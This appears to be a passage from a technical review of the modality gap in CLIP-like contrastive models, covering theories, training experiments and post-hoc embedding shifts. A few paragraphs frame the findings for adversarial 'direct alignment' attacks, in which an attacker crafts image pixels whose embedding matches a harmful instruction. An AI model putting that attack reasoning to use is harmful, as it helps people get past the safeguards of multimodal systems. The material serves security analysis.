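Zhang and colleagues attribute the offset to dimensional collapse, meaning that embeddings vary along far fewer directions than the space has. In an untrained CLIP model with 512 dimensions, they found that 25 directions carry 99% of the variance in image embeddings and 230 carry 99% of the variance in caption embeddings. Even if none of these directions overlap, at least 257 dimensions remain in which both modalities are nearly constant. The random weights give images and captions different constants, so the two groups are separated before training begins. Embeddings of the same modality share the same constants and therefore resemble each other, which would explain the cone effect.

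In this account training preserves the gap because the loss has no gradient in those dimensions. Zhang and colleagues write the movement of image $i$ as proportional to

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(y_i - y_j), \qquad \alpha_j = Q^x(i,j) + Q^y(i,j)$$

Every term is a difference between two caption embeddings. If all the caption embeddings have the same coordinate in some direction, every difference is zero in that direction, so no image embedding can move along it.

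Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 synthetic pairs that were constant in 257 of 512 dimensions. Over 200,000 steps of gradient descent, the pairs aligned in the dimensions that varied, but the distance in the constant dimensions fell only from 0.99 to 0.82. They attribute that drop mainly to rescaling the embeddings to length one.

The formula holds only if the probabilities that each image receives from all the captions add up to 1, which is the same balance that Chowers and colleagues need. Zhang and colleagues derive this condition from the assumption that all images and captions are equally frequent, but that assumption doesn't guarantee it, because the loss normalises the two sets of probabilities separately.

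Chowers and colleagues use this to argue that dimensional collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In one simulation, they started with two clusters that varied equally in every direction, and a gap remained after training. In another, each modality initially varied along a single line, with no variation along the gap, and training closed the gap completely. Points near the middle of each line at first received more than their share of probability and moved away from the other modality faster than points at the ends. This bent the lines, so each modality began to vary along the gap.

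These simulations had only a few points in two or three dimensions, so they refute a general rule but don't show what happens in 512 dimensions. Despite the dispute, both accounts require a direction in which neither modality varies. Zhang and colleagues find such directions in the untrained network, while Chowers and colleagues prove that training can create one.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the residual mismatch. Let $r$ be an image's margin, the similarity with its own caption minus the highest similarity with any wrong one. They show that the image's loss falls below a small value $\delta$ once

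$$r \geq \tau \log \frac{o(\tau)}{\exp(\delta) - 1}$$

where $o(\tau)$ lies between 1 and the number of captions $n$ and increases with the temperature. In the worst case all the wrong captions tie, and $o(\tau)$ is about $n$. For a batch of CLIP's size, the margin of 0.15 that keeps the loss near 0.01 at the final temperature would then have to be 1.05 at the initial one. An image can be anywhere in the region where its margin is large enough, and training has almost no reason to move it further. The lower the temperature, the larger this region becomes.

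### Where the loss is lowest

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) looked for the arrangement of embeddings with the lowest possible loss, without considering how the embeddings move during training. They let the number of pairs grow without limit and assumed that each modality follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of the normal distribution. They measured the gap as the angle between the average image direction and the average text direction, which is about 78 degrees for a large CLIP model on COCO.

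If the encoders can produce any arrangement, the loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. If each modality has to stay in a cone of fixed width, the lowest loss still requires the centres of the two cones to coincide. Temperature does not change this result. Yi and colleagues conclude that the cone effect does not cause the gap.

A gap appears only under a third assumption, that images lie in one hyperplane through the origin (a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space) and captions in another. The gap then shrinks to the smallest angle the two hyperplanes can make. Yi and colleagues call dimensional collapse the true origin of the gap.

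However, the third result assumes much of what it is meant to explain. In Yi and colleagues' proof, the loss keeps falling as the hyperplanes turn towards each other, and they stop at a positive angle only because the theorem rules out anything smaller. The theorem doesn't explain what would keep the hyperplanes of two trained encoders from turning further. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the cause of dimensional collapse open. Zhang and colleagues' gradient analysis suggests one possible obstacle, since the gradient doesn't move embeddings along directions in which they don't vary.

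The claim that the cone effect is irrelevant only appears to contradict Liang and colleagues, because the two analyses address different questions. Chowers and colleagues accept that a minimum without a gap exists but argue that gradient descent never reaches it when it starts from two separate cones, and both can be true. For a trained model like CLIP, the path training takes seems to matter more than a minimum it does not reach.

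Starting positions cannot be the whole explanation either. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) reports that a gap appeared during training even though there was none at the start, and Mager and colleagues saw the same with two identically initialised encoders.

### Errors that training cannot remove

Mager and colleagues propose a mechanism that does not depend on where the encoders start. They assume that a model always gets some matches wrong, because its encoders are imperfect. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ with caption $j$. When a wrong caption scores highest and the temperature is very low, the loss for that image is approximately

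$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, if a wrong caption's similarity to an image exceeds the correct caption's by 0.05, the loss is about 5. Moving all the similarities halfway towards their mean reduces the difference to 0.025 and the loss to about 2.5, without changing the ranking. This also shrinks the margins of correct matches, but that adds little loss as long as the margins remain large compared with the temperature. Low temperatures therefore favour a narrow range of similarities, in which all captions are about equally similar to any given image.

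A simulation by Liang and colleagues fits this argument. They placed six images and six captions on a sphere and arranged two of the pairs so that each image was nearer to the other's caption. At a low temperature, moving the captions towards the images increased the loss. This barrier gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, and it was absent when all the pairs matched correctly. Temperature therefore has a role when errors are unavoidable that it doesn't have in the perfect minimum of Yi and colleagues.

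The last step of the argument by Mager and colleagues is looser. Narrowing the range of similarities does not by itself put captions far from images, because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between similarities and is the same whether the range is centred on 0.2 or 0.9. The argument also needs a reason for the mean to be low, such as the pressure to keep mismatched pairs apart.

There is less theory about information imbalance, the explanation that Schrodi and colleagues favour. Chowers and colleagues considered two images with the same caption and showed that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so an uninformative caption need not create a gap. But their example has only one caption, so the model doesn't have to tell captions apart. It doesn't show what happens in a large batch, where many brief captions partly fit the same detailed picture and the unavoidable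 errors that Mager and colleagues assume would be common.

### Which caption is nearest, and how near it is

All these accounts allow a model to match images and captions correctly while keeping them far apart. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, give the exact condition under which a model with a trainable temperature can bring its loss as close to zero as it likes. For the part of the contrastive loss that matches images to captions, each image $i$ needs a threshold $b_i$ such that

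$$x_i \cdot y_i \geq b_i + m \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i \cdot y_j \leq b_i - m \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

with some positive margin $m$. The right caption has to score above the threshold and every wrong caption below it. Nothing requires the right caption to score close to 1. A search for the nearest caption succeeds every time, even if no image is near its caption in absolute terms. SigLIP's loss requires the same threshold for all images, but it too leaves images and captions free to stay apart.

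Bangachev and colleagues also prove that, at zero loss, a flat boundary separates all the images from all the captions if there are more pairs than dimensions and every threshold is smaller in size than the margin. The first condition is easy to meet. SigLIP 2, for instance, has about a thousand dimensions and was trained on about ten billion pairs. The second requires every mismatched pair to have a negative similarity, whereas CLIP's mismatched pairs have positive similarities on average. The theorem therefore doesn't explain CLIP's gap, though it may apply to SigLIP. All eight SigLIP models they tested on ImageNet had perfectly separable images and texts.

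A short calculation shows how much freedom the loss leaves. Add the same vector $w$ to every caption embedding:

$$x_i \cdot (y_j + w) = x_i \cdot y_j + x_i \cdot w$$

For a given image, the extra term is the same for every caption, so it cancels when the loss compares captions. When the loss compares images for a given caption, the term cancels if $w$ is orthogonal to the differences between images, because $x_i \cdot w$ is then the same for every image. If $w$ is also orthogonal to the differences between captions, all the shifted captions have the same length. Scaling them back to length one then multiplies every similarity by the same factor, as changing the temperature would.

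The gap vector nearly meets both conditions, so moving all the captions along it would change the distance between the modalities but leave almost every ranking unchanged. Chowers and colleagues prove that such a shift preserves nearest neighbours when the orthogonality is exact. They also argue that the distance still affects how well a model withstands noise.

The loss therefore largely determines which caption is nearest to an image, but it barely constrains where the text region lies relative to the image region, and direct alignment depends on that relative position.

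If the gap vector were exactly orthogonal to both modalities, every image embedding in the ordinary image region would be at least 0.82 from any text embedding, so their cosine similarity could be at most 0.66. But an attacker can choose pixels that no photograph contains, and the theorems do not rule out an embedding outside that region for such an image. Indirect alignment avoids the gap because its target embedding also comes from the image encoder.

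The position of a harmful instruction's embedding is even less constrained than that of a caption's. The theorems describe texts that have a matching image, and the loss fixes the positions of those texts only through comparisons with images. If an instruction resembles no caption in the training data, its position depends mostly on how the text encoder generalises from those captions.

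## Training experiments that create or shrink the gap

Researchers can test each explanation of the modality gap by training a new model without the suspected cause. If the gap comes from random starting weights, for example, two encoders that start with the same weights should finish training without a gap. Several groups have run such experiments, most with far less data than CLIP used. Yi and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for the competing explanations comes from small numbers of pairs.

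### Two encoders for the same kind of input

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe removed three suspected causes of the gap at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, so there was only one modality. Before training, they shifted the second encoder's embeddings to overlap with the first's. They also gave both encoders the same 2,048 COCO photographs, so every pair matched perfectly.

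After 1,200 passes through the photographs, the contrastive loss had fallen to zero, but the length of the gap vector had grown from 0 to 0.06. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder produced an embedding had risen from chance to 100%. The offset was therefore consistent, though very small. Two embeddings that differed only by this offset would have a cosine similarity of about 0.998.

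Mager and colleagues produced a much larger gap with handwritten digits. They made two altered versions of each digit by rotating, cropping and adding noise, and gave one version to each of two small image encoders that started with identical weights. They repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1. At 0.01 the gap vector had a length of 0.75, close to CLIP's 0.82. The length fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed at about that level at higher temperatures. A classifier could tell the two encoders apart perfectly at low temperatures but did no better than chance at high ones.

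A large gap therefore doesn't require two modalities or two starting points. Mager and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't depend on peculiarities of the data, but their experiment supports this less well. They altered the two versions of each digit independently, so each version had details the other lacked. A rotated and noisy seven could easily resemble a seven written by someone else more than the other version of the same digit.

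To test how much such differences matter, Schrodi and colleagues repeated Fahim and colleagues' experiment, but started both encoders with the same weights, because shifting one set of embeddings can leave it rotated relative to the other. With identical photographs, the final gap was 0.058, almost exactly the earlier result. When they randomly cropped and resized the second photograph half of the time, the gap rose to 0.265. Both versions matched every test photograph correctly.

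Most of the gap in that experiment came from the cropping, so the large gap between encoders of altered digits doesn't contradict the small gap between encoders of identical photographs. The digit experiment also shows that a gap can form without one input being richer than the other, as long as each has something the other lacks.

### Captions that leave things out

Captions leave out much of what is in a picture. To vary how much they leave out, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset of digits that differed in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Each caption named the digit and one to five of these attributes. The images stayed the same, so only the completeness of the captions changed.

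The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes. When they named all five, training closed the gap even if it had been large at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the contrastive loss simply preserves the cones of an untrained network. But these models were small. The embedding sizes that Schrodi and colleagues list for this dataset are 12 to 18 dimensions, compared with 512 or more in CLIP.

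They found the same trend with real photographs. They trained three CLIP models on about nine million image-text pairs from the web, one with full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter. The model with full captions had the smallest gap and the best retrieval. Cutting a caption can remove the main subject as well as minor details, so this experiment shows the effect of missing information in general. Shorter captions also fit more of the other images in a batch, which creates the unavoidable errors that Mager and colleagues blame for the gap.

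Removing poorly matched pairs from the training data also reduced the gap. For the smallest of the four web pools, the gap's length on COCO fell from 0.73 without filtering to between 0.35 and 0.52, depending on the filter. For the largest pool, it fell only from 0.88 to about 0.85. Filtering leaves fewer pairs, and smaller unfiltered pools tended to have smaller gaps, so some of the reduction may come from the smaller dataset.

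Schrodi and colleagues used a small example to show that mismatched pairs can make a gap optimal. They placed two images and two captions on a circle and paired each image twice with its own caption and once with the other caption. They searched the possible positions in steps of six degrees. The loss was lowest with each image 84 degrees from its own caption and 126 degrees from the other. Without the mismatches, each image would coincide with its caption.

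### Temperature and dimension

In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that CLIP's learned temperature falls too quickly for the gap to close. They trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO, and the standard version, with a learned temperature, finished with a gap of 0.294. With the temperature fixed at 0.04 the gap was 0.122, at 0.07 it was 0.033, and at 0.1 it was 0.019. Schedules that raised the temperature steadily during training also reduced the gap, to between 0.088 and 0.198.

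The COCO captions used to train these models are as incomplete as the baseline's, so incomplete captions alone don't produce a large gap. When the digits had complete captions, the gap closed even though the model was free to learn a low temperature. Together, these experiments suggest that a large gap needs both imperfect matches and a low temperature. The simulation by Liang and colleagues supports this, since removing either condition removed the barrier to closing the gap.

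Another experiment by Schrodi and colleagues suggests how the two are connected. They continued training the full-caption model on quarter captions, which make it harder to tell which caption belongs to which image. The model then does best by spreading its probabilities more widely, either by raising the temperature or by making true pairs less similar compared with wrong ones. When Schrodi and colleagues froze the temperature, leaving only the second option, the gap grew considerably more than when the temperature could change. They describe the gap as giving the model flexibility, because the model can adjust the certainty of each match separately, while the temperature affects all matches at once. They don't claim that the gap itself causes the change in certainty.

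The gap also grew with the number of embedding dimensions. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's final layer to produce smaller embeddings, then fine-tuned the model (continued training it on new data) on COCO, keeping the temperature at 0.01. The gap was 0.10 with 32 dimensions, 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128. With only three dimensions and 1,000 pairs, a CLIP model's gap closed completely.

This weakens one piece of evidence that the contrastive loss can close the gap by itself. Schrodi and colleagues optimised 1,000 random pairs of embeddings directly, without encoders, and reduced their relative gap from 0.50 to 0.006. But they used eight dimensions, and one would expect a starting value of 0.50 from random points scattered over the same sphere. The test therefore shows that the loss can bring true pairs together when the two groups already overlap, but not that it can merge two separate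 clusters in 512 dimensions.

The starting position still has some influence. Yaras and colleagues randomly initialised CLIP 100 times and found that the gap always grew during the first ten training steps, by about 0.15 on average. They attribute this to the many wrong matches an untrained model makes. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the initial gap by first training a model only to spread its embeddings over the sphere. When they switched to the ordinary contrastive loss, the image and caption embeddings began to separate again.

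### Losses that reduce the gap

Since the contrastive loss leaves images and captions free to stay apart, one remedy is to add terms that penalise this directly. Fahim and colleagues added two main ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \sum_{i,j} e^{-2\|x_i - x_j\|^2} - \log N$$

The first added loss term is the mean squared distance between an image and its own caption. The second falls as images move farther apart, and the loss includes the same term for captions. Without the second term, training could reduce the first by placing all the embeddings close together. In the 128-dimensional model, the added terms reduced the gap from 0.66 to 0.08. Retrieval hardly changed, with the right caption ranking first for 26% of images instead of 28%. Accuracy rose from 13% to 14% on ImageNet and from 42% to 48% on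 another collection of object photographs.

Mager and colleagues changed which wrong answers are used in training. The ordinary loss compares images only with captions, so it never penalises the model for placing all the images together, far from the text. Mager and colleagues swapped the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch before computing the loss, so that some of an image's wrong answers were other images and some of a caption's were other captions.

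CLIP's similarity scores show why this works. Two random images have an average similarity of about 0.47, compared with about 0.26 for an image and its own caption. At a temperature of 0.02, a wrong image at 0.47 would outweigh the right caption by about 36,000 to one. The model can only reduce the resulting penalty by moving images apart or bringing them closer to their captions.

With the digits at a temperature of 0.01, the mixed loss reduced the gap from 0.75 to 0.09. It also made the digits harder to identify from their embeddings, lowering a linear classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 88.1%. Mager and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with different losses:

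| Loss | Starting or fixed temperature | Gap | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, high temperature | 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Added alignment and uniformity terms | 0.01 | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| Mixed, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.02 | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Mixed, 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.02 | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

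Exchanging 1% of the pairs removed most of the gap without harming retrieval and slightly improved classification. Exchanging half of them narrowed the gap further but lowered ImageNet accuracy. The advantage of the 1% version is modest. Mager and colleagues also chose its starting temperature after trying several, while the ordinary loss started at CLIP's usual 0.01.

Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, trained models from scratch at a larger scale, on 12 million image-text pairs from the web. They first made the image and text encoders share most of their weights, which raised the average similarity between matching images and captions on COCO from 0.47 to 0.62. They then added a penalty for similarity between different images, weaker for images whose captions had similar meanings, which raised the average to 0.67.

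The full method improved both retrieval and classification. The right COCO caption ranked first for 35.1% of images, up from 31.4%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.8%. Sharing weights alone had mixed effects. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, from 61.5% to 56.9%, and adding the penalty then raised it to 69.3%. Some of that gain came from a separate language model used to judge which captions were similar. Without it, accuracy was 64.2%.

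*TeMo* (2026) varies the temperature from pair to pair and adds objectives that compare items of the same modality. This combination produced the smallest gap of the variants tested.

### Groups, rankings and true pairs

Grassucci and colleagues argue that closing the gap matters most for tasks that depend on groups, such as clustering. Retrieval depends only on rankings, but to put all cat pictures and cat captions in one cluster, a model needs their embeddings to be close together in absolute terms.

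Their loss also penalises the distance between an image and its caption, but it spreads out the midpoints of the pairs instead of the individual embeddings. This keeps different pairs apart without pulling an image away from its own caption. On COCO, the loss reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.03. Clusters also matched the true categories better, raising the V-measure from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100. Retrieval got worse, with the right match ranking first in 70.3% of searches instead of 74.6%.

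The improvement in clustering may not come from closing the gap itself. Grassucci and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed temperature, which had a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.47, but its V-measure was still 13.0. On CIFAR-10, their own loss reduced the gap from 0.86 to 0.09, but the V-measure rose by less than one point. Their loss also changes how the pairs are spread and how close each image is to its caption, and either change could explain the better clusters on COCO.

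The studies disagree more about retrieval. Yaras and colleagues found that models with a smaller gap retrieved captions better, while zero-shot classification depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread. Mager and colleagues found that raising the temperature closed the gap but ruined retrieval. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the temperatures they chose. Yaras and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.1 or below, whereas Mager and colleagues went up to 0.70, where even large differences in similarity have little effect on the loss. Yaras and colleagues also trained new models on COCO alone, while Mager and colleagues started from a CLIP model already trained on 400 million pairs, which had more retrieval ability to lose.

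The starting model may also explain why the terms added by Fahim and colleagues improved classification accuracy in their own tests but lowered it in the table above. Their models had a new final layer and an ImageNet accuracy of 13% with the ordinary loss, compared with 51.9% for the model in the table. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's consequences vary by task and that no single remedy works for every task.

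For direct alignment, an image's distance from a particular text matters more than the distance between the average image and average text embeddings, and the remedies affect the two distances differently. When Grassucci and colleagues trained a model on COCO with the loss terms proposed by Fahim and colleagues, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.17, but the average similarity between images and their own captions also fell, from 0.34 to 0.11. This put a typical image 84 degrees from its caption instead of 70, even though the image and caption regions overlapped. In Fahim and colleagues' own experiments, the same terms had brought matching images and captions closer together, so the effect seems to depend on the training setup.

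Grassucci and colleagues designed a loss that brought true pairs closer, raising their average similarity to 0.77. The gap is only 0.03, so almost all the remaining distance is residual mismatch. A typical image is still about 40 degrees from its caption, even though the model was trained specifically to bring the two together.

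## What happens when the gap is moved after training

The gap vector $\Delta$ is an average, so individual image-caption pairs can differ from it. Suppose that none did, and that every image embedding $x$ and its caption's embedding $y$ satisfied

$$x - y = \Delta$$

If the gap is a constant offset, adding the gap vector to any text embedding would give the embedding of the matching image. An attacker could then replace a target in the text region, which ordinary images never reach, with one in the image region, and direct alignment would be much easier. Researchers can test this hypothesis on trained models, because moving embeddings requires no retraining.

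### How constant the offset is

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen et al., 2023) measured the differences between the CLIP embeddings of COCO images and their captions. The differences had an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with the gap vector. Since $0.70^2$ is 0.49, the gap vector again accounts for about half of the squared distance. Averaging the differences within each object category raised the cosine to 0.94, which leaves only about 12% for the residual mismatch.

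They conclude that the gap is approximately constant, particularly for categories. But averaging makes the gap look more constant than it is in single pairs, because the residuals, each pair's deviations from the gap vector, partly cancel whatever their size. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy put COCO pairs into random groups of 100 and found that the groups' average differences between image and text embeddings pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. A residual of 0.90 in each pair shrinks to about 0.09 in the average of 100 pairs, so a cosine of 0.99 is expected even though single pairs are far from the gap vector.

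An attacker needs an image that matches one particular text. After Gu and colleagues shifted captions by the mean difference, the captions were still about 52 degrees from their own images. Two random COCO images are about 62 degrees apart in another version of CLIP, so a shifted caption is only slightly closer to its own image than an unrelated image is.

### Why a classifier can ignore the offset

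Even a large offset need not matter to a model that uses the embeddings. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, which multiplies an embedding $u$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score for each category. Let $e_c$ be the target scores for category $c$, shifted so that they average zero over the data. Training chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - e_c\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

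on image embeddings, where $\lambda > 0$ penalises large weights. The proposition has three conditions: every pair differs by exactly $\Delta$, all images have the same coordinate along $\Delta$, and the images average zero in the remaining directions. The classifier then gives an image and its caption identical scores, $Wx = Wy$.

To prove it, write each image as $x = x_\perp + \kappa\Delta$, where $x_\perp$ is orthogonal to the gap vector and $\kappa$ is the same for all images. Because both $x_\perp$ and the targets average zero, the cross term vanishes and the error splits in two:

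$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - e_c\|^2 = \kappa^2\|W\Delta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx_\perp - e_c\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $W\Delta$. The other term and the penalty are both smallest when $W\Delta = 0$, so training makes the classifier ignore the gap vector. Its outputs for $x$ and $y$ are then the same, because $Wx - Wy = W\Delta = 0$. Intuitively, a coordinate that is the same for every image does not help distinguish categories. The argument also applies to a classifier trained on text and then used on images, because captions that differ from their images only by $\Delta$ meet the same conditions.

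Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues tested the prediction in both directions. On COCO, the task was to detect 80 kinds of object from a picture or a caption using linear classifiers. The score is the average over the 80 kinds of F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found. On ImageNet, the texts were category names in 80 sentence templates. Centring removes the offset by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding.

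| Trained on | Tested on | COCO F1 | COCO F1, centred | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet accuracy, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 67.9% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Images | Text | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Text | Text | 66.3% | 66.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Text | Images | 48.3% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The classifiers do transfer, since a random one scored about 4% on COCO. Centring recovered about half of the loss from images to text on COCO, but almost none from text to images, the direction that matters when an image has to replace text. A version of F1 that pools all the objects did improve in that direction, from 53.2% to 57.8%. If the gap were only a constant offset, centring would have removed the whole loss from switching modality. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to the templates, which they say are too uniform to teach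 a classifier good boundaries. That is plausible, but it also means that such texts do not vary as photographs do.

They also used text in place of images to predict where image classifiers would fail, with mixed results. For waterbirds photographed on land, the predicted accuracy was 32.6% and the real accuracy 32.3%. For pink triangles in a collection of simple shapes, the predicted accuracy was 50% and the real accuracy 99%.

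### Training on text and running on images

Captioning is a harder test because the model has to recover a whole sentence from the embedding. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their CLIP text embeddings, without any images, and then gave it image embeddings. They also trained an image generator on image embeddings and then gave it text embeddings. In each case they tried removing the offset, adding random noise to the embeddings during training, and doing both. CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, so higher is better. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

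| Change | Captioning (CIDEr) | Image generation (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| Offset removed | 25.2 | 21.7 |
| Noise added | 87.6 | 19.8 |
| Both | 93.3 | 19.6 |

Removing the offset helped in both tasks, but noise mattered far more for captioning because images and captions remain mismatched after centring. An image is still about 0.90 from its caption, while two unrelated captions are only about 1.14 apart. Without noise, the language model is trained only on exact text embeddings and never has to produce the right sentence from a point that far from any caption. Noise trains it to produce the same sentence from a wide region around each text embedding. In the examples that Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy inspected, removing the offset made the captions more fluent, while noise made them more faithful to the picture.

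Gu and colleagues had used noise without removing the offset. With one caption per image, their CIDEr score rose from 16.4 to 80.5, and to 95.4 when they tuned the amount of noise. The same model trained on images scored 113.2. On the task of judging whether a picture supports a statement, noise raised accuracy from 68.2% to 75.9%, close to the 77.7% that a model trained on images reached. Noise did not help on a standard set of questions about pictures, where accuracy was 60.2% without it and 59.6% with it.

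Gu and colleagues added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each of the embedding's 768 dimensions. The resulting noise vector has a length of about 2.2, more than twice that of the embedding, so a noisy caption embedding has a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the original. The language model can still recover the sentence because the noise spreads over all the dimensions, and little of it falls along the directions that distinguish one caption from another. This is consistent with *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025), which found that noise had little effect on which captions a system retrieved.

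Gu and colleagues then tested the offset by adding a constant vector to all the text embeddings during training, along with the usual noise. Moving the text embeddings towards the image embeddings by the mean difference lowered the captioning score from 94.4 to 92.8, so closing most of the offset brought no benefit. Moving them the same distance in the opposite direction lowered the score to 84.3, and a random shift of that length lowered it to 89.3. The noise had apparently made the model tolerant of shifts, including the gap vector.

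Bringing texts closer to their images did not reliably help either. Gu and colleagues fitted a linear map from text embeddings to image embeddings, using image-text pairs from the web. It raised the average similarity on COCO from 0.26 to 0.75 but lowered the captioning score from 94.3 to 81.8. Noise that imitated the real differences between COCO images and captions, including how those differences vary together across dimensions, worked better and raised the score to 106.5. The remaining mismatch therefore has a structure that neither a constant offset nor uniform noise captures, and it depends on the kind of images and texts.

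The same approach works for tasks that depend on rankings. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) assumes a constant gap plus random noise and proves that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} \leq \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} \leq e^{\nu^2} \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the loss when a model compares texts with texts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$ is the average loss when it compares texts with videos, and $\nu$ depends on the noise. The constant cancels when the model subtracts one similarity from another, but the noise does not. *TextME* (2026) applies centring to other kinds of input, using averages from unpaired samples, so that a network can learn from text descriptions alone.

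### Mixing the two groups in a search

Searches over a mixed pool of images and texts give more direct evidence of a large common offset. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that subtracting each modality's average embedding significantly improved these searches. In *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025), Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues improved mixed searches for nearly all the models they tested by using a Procrustes transformation, which rotates or reflects one set of embeddings to fit another.

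Mixing image and text embeddings together is easier than matching each image to its caption. Role and colleagues used optimal transport, which maps one set of points onto another while moving them as little as possible overall. With CLIP on COCO, this changed the average rank of the first search result of the other type from 732 or 2,474, depending on the direction of the search, to 3 or 8. But searching with an image returned the right caption in the top 20 for only 26% of images.

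A spectral method raised this to 68%. It gives each text or image new coordinates based on its similarities to all the items of the other kind, so it uses the rankings that CLIP already gets right. Since it relies on similarities across a whole collection, its success does not mean that a single vector can convert a text embedding into an image embedding.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found a similar conflict. Matching the average image and text embeddings gave better retrieval than a method based on the concepts they share, but only the concept-based method made the two distributions overlap. Two groups can have the same average and still occupy different regions, like a disc and a ring centered around it.

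### Why the loss rises when the gap closes

Liang and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings together in steps. They subtracted $\lambda\Delta$ from every image embedding, added $\lambda\Delta$ to every text embedding, scaled the results back to length one, and computed the contrastive loss on 5,000 COCO pairs. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. At higher temperatures this increase gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

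The loss could rise even if the offset were constant and exactly orthogonal to the variation within each group, so the result is weaker evidence against a constant offset than it looks. Such a shift changes no ranking, but scaling the embeddings back to length one has the same effect as changing the temperature. With CLIP's averages on COCO, closing the gap completely would magnify the differences between similarities by about 20%, as if the temperature had fallen from 0.01 to 0.0083, and mistaken matches would add more to the loss. At a high temperature, where the model is too uncertain, larger differences would reduce the loss instead, which fits what Liang and colleagues saw. Their experiment shows that this shift does not improve CLIP on its training objective, but it is little evidence of how far individual pairs depart from the average.

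Changes in accuracy are more informative, because rescaling all labels' scores equally cannot change which label scores highest for an image. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy was best with a larger gap on three datasets and with a smaller gap on two, with gains of 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Since they report the best of many shifts for each dataset, the smallest gains could be due to chance.

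*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that closing the gap with a shift distorts the arrangement of the embeddings and substantially lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. CIFAR-100 was one of the two datasets on which Liang and colleagues found a small gain from reducing the gap. The results probably differ because the shifts were different sizes.

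### Predictions that concentrate on a few labels

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found such a pattern across ten image collections. Average accuracy rose slightly as they began to close the gap, then fell as they continued. Their derivation starts from the score of image $x$ with the text embedding $t_c$ of label $c$ after a shift of strength $\alpha$:

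$$(x - \alpha\Delta)\cdot(t_c + \alpha\Delta) = x \cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot\Delta - \alpha\, \Delta\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

For a given image, only $x \cdot t_c$ and $-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c$ differ between labels. The second term comes from the shift and raises or lowers each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. If all the labels had the same coordinate along the gap vector, this term would be the same for all of them and the predictions would not change. In practice their coordinates differ slightly, which can change the prediction when labels have similar scores.

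At $\alpha = 0.5$, where the two averages coincide before rescaling, Sato and colleagues compared each label's bonus with the number of images that CLIP assigned to that label. The rank correlation averaged 0.74 across the ten collections. At the shift strength with the highest accuracy, the shift corrected 3,487 predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the strength with the lowest accuracy, it corrected 5,238 and made 33,804 wrong. On average, the five most common wrong labels accounted for 67% of these new errors.

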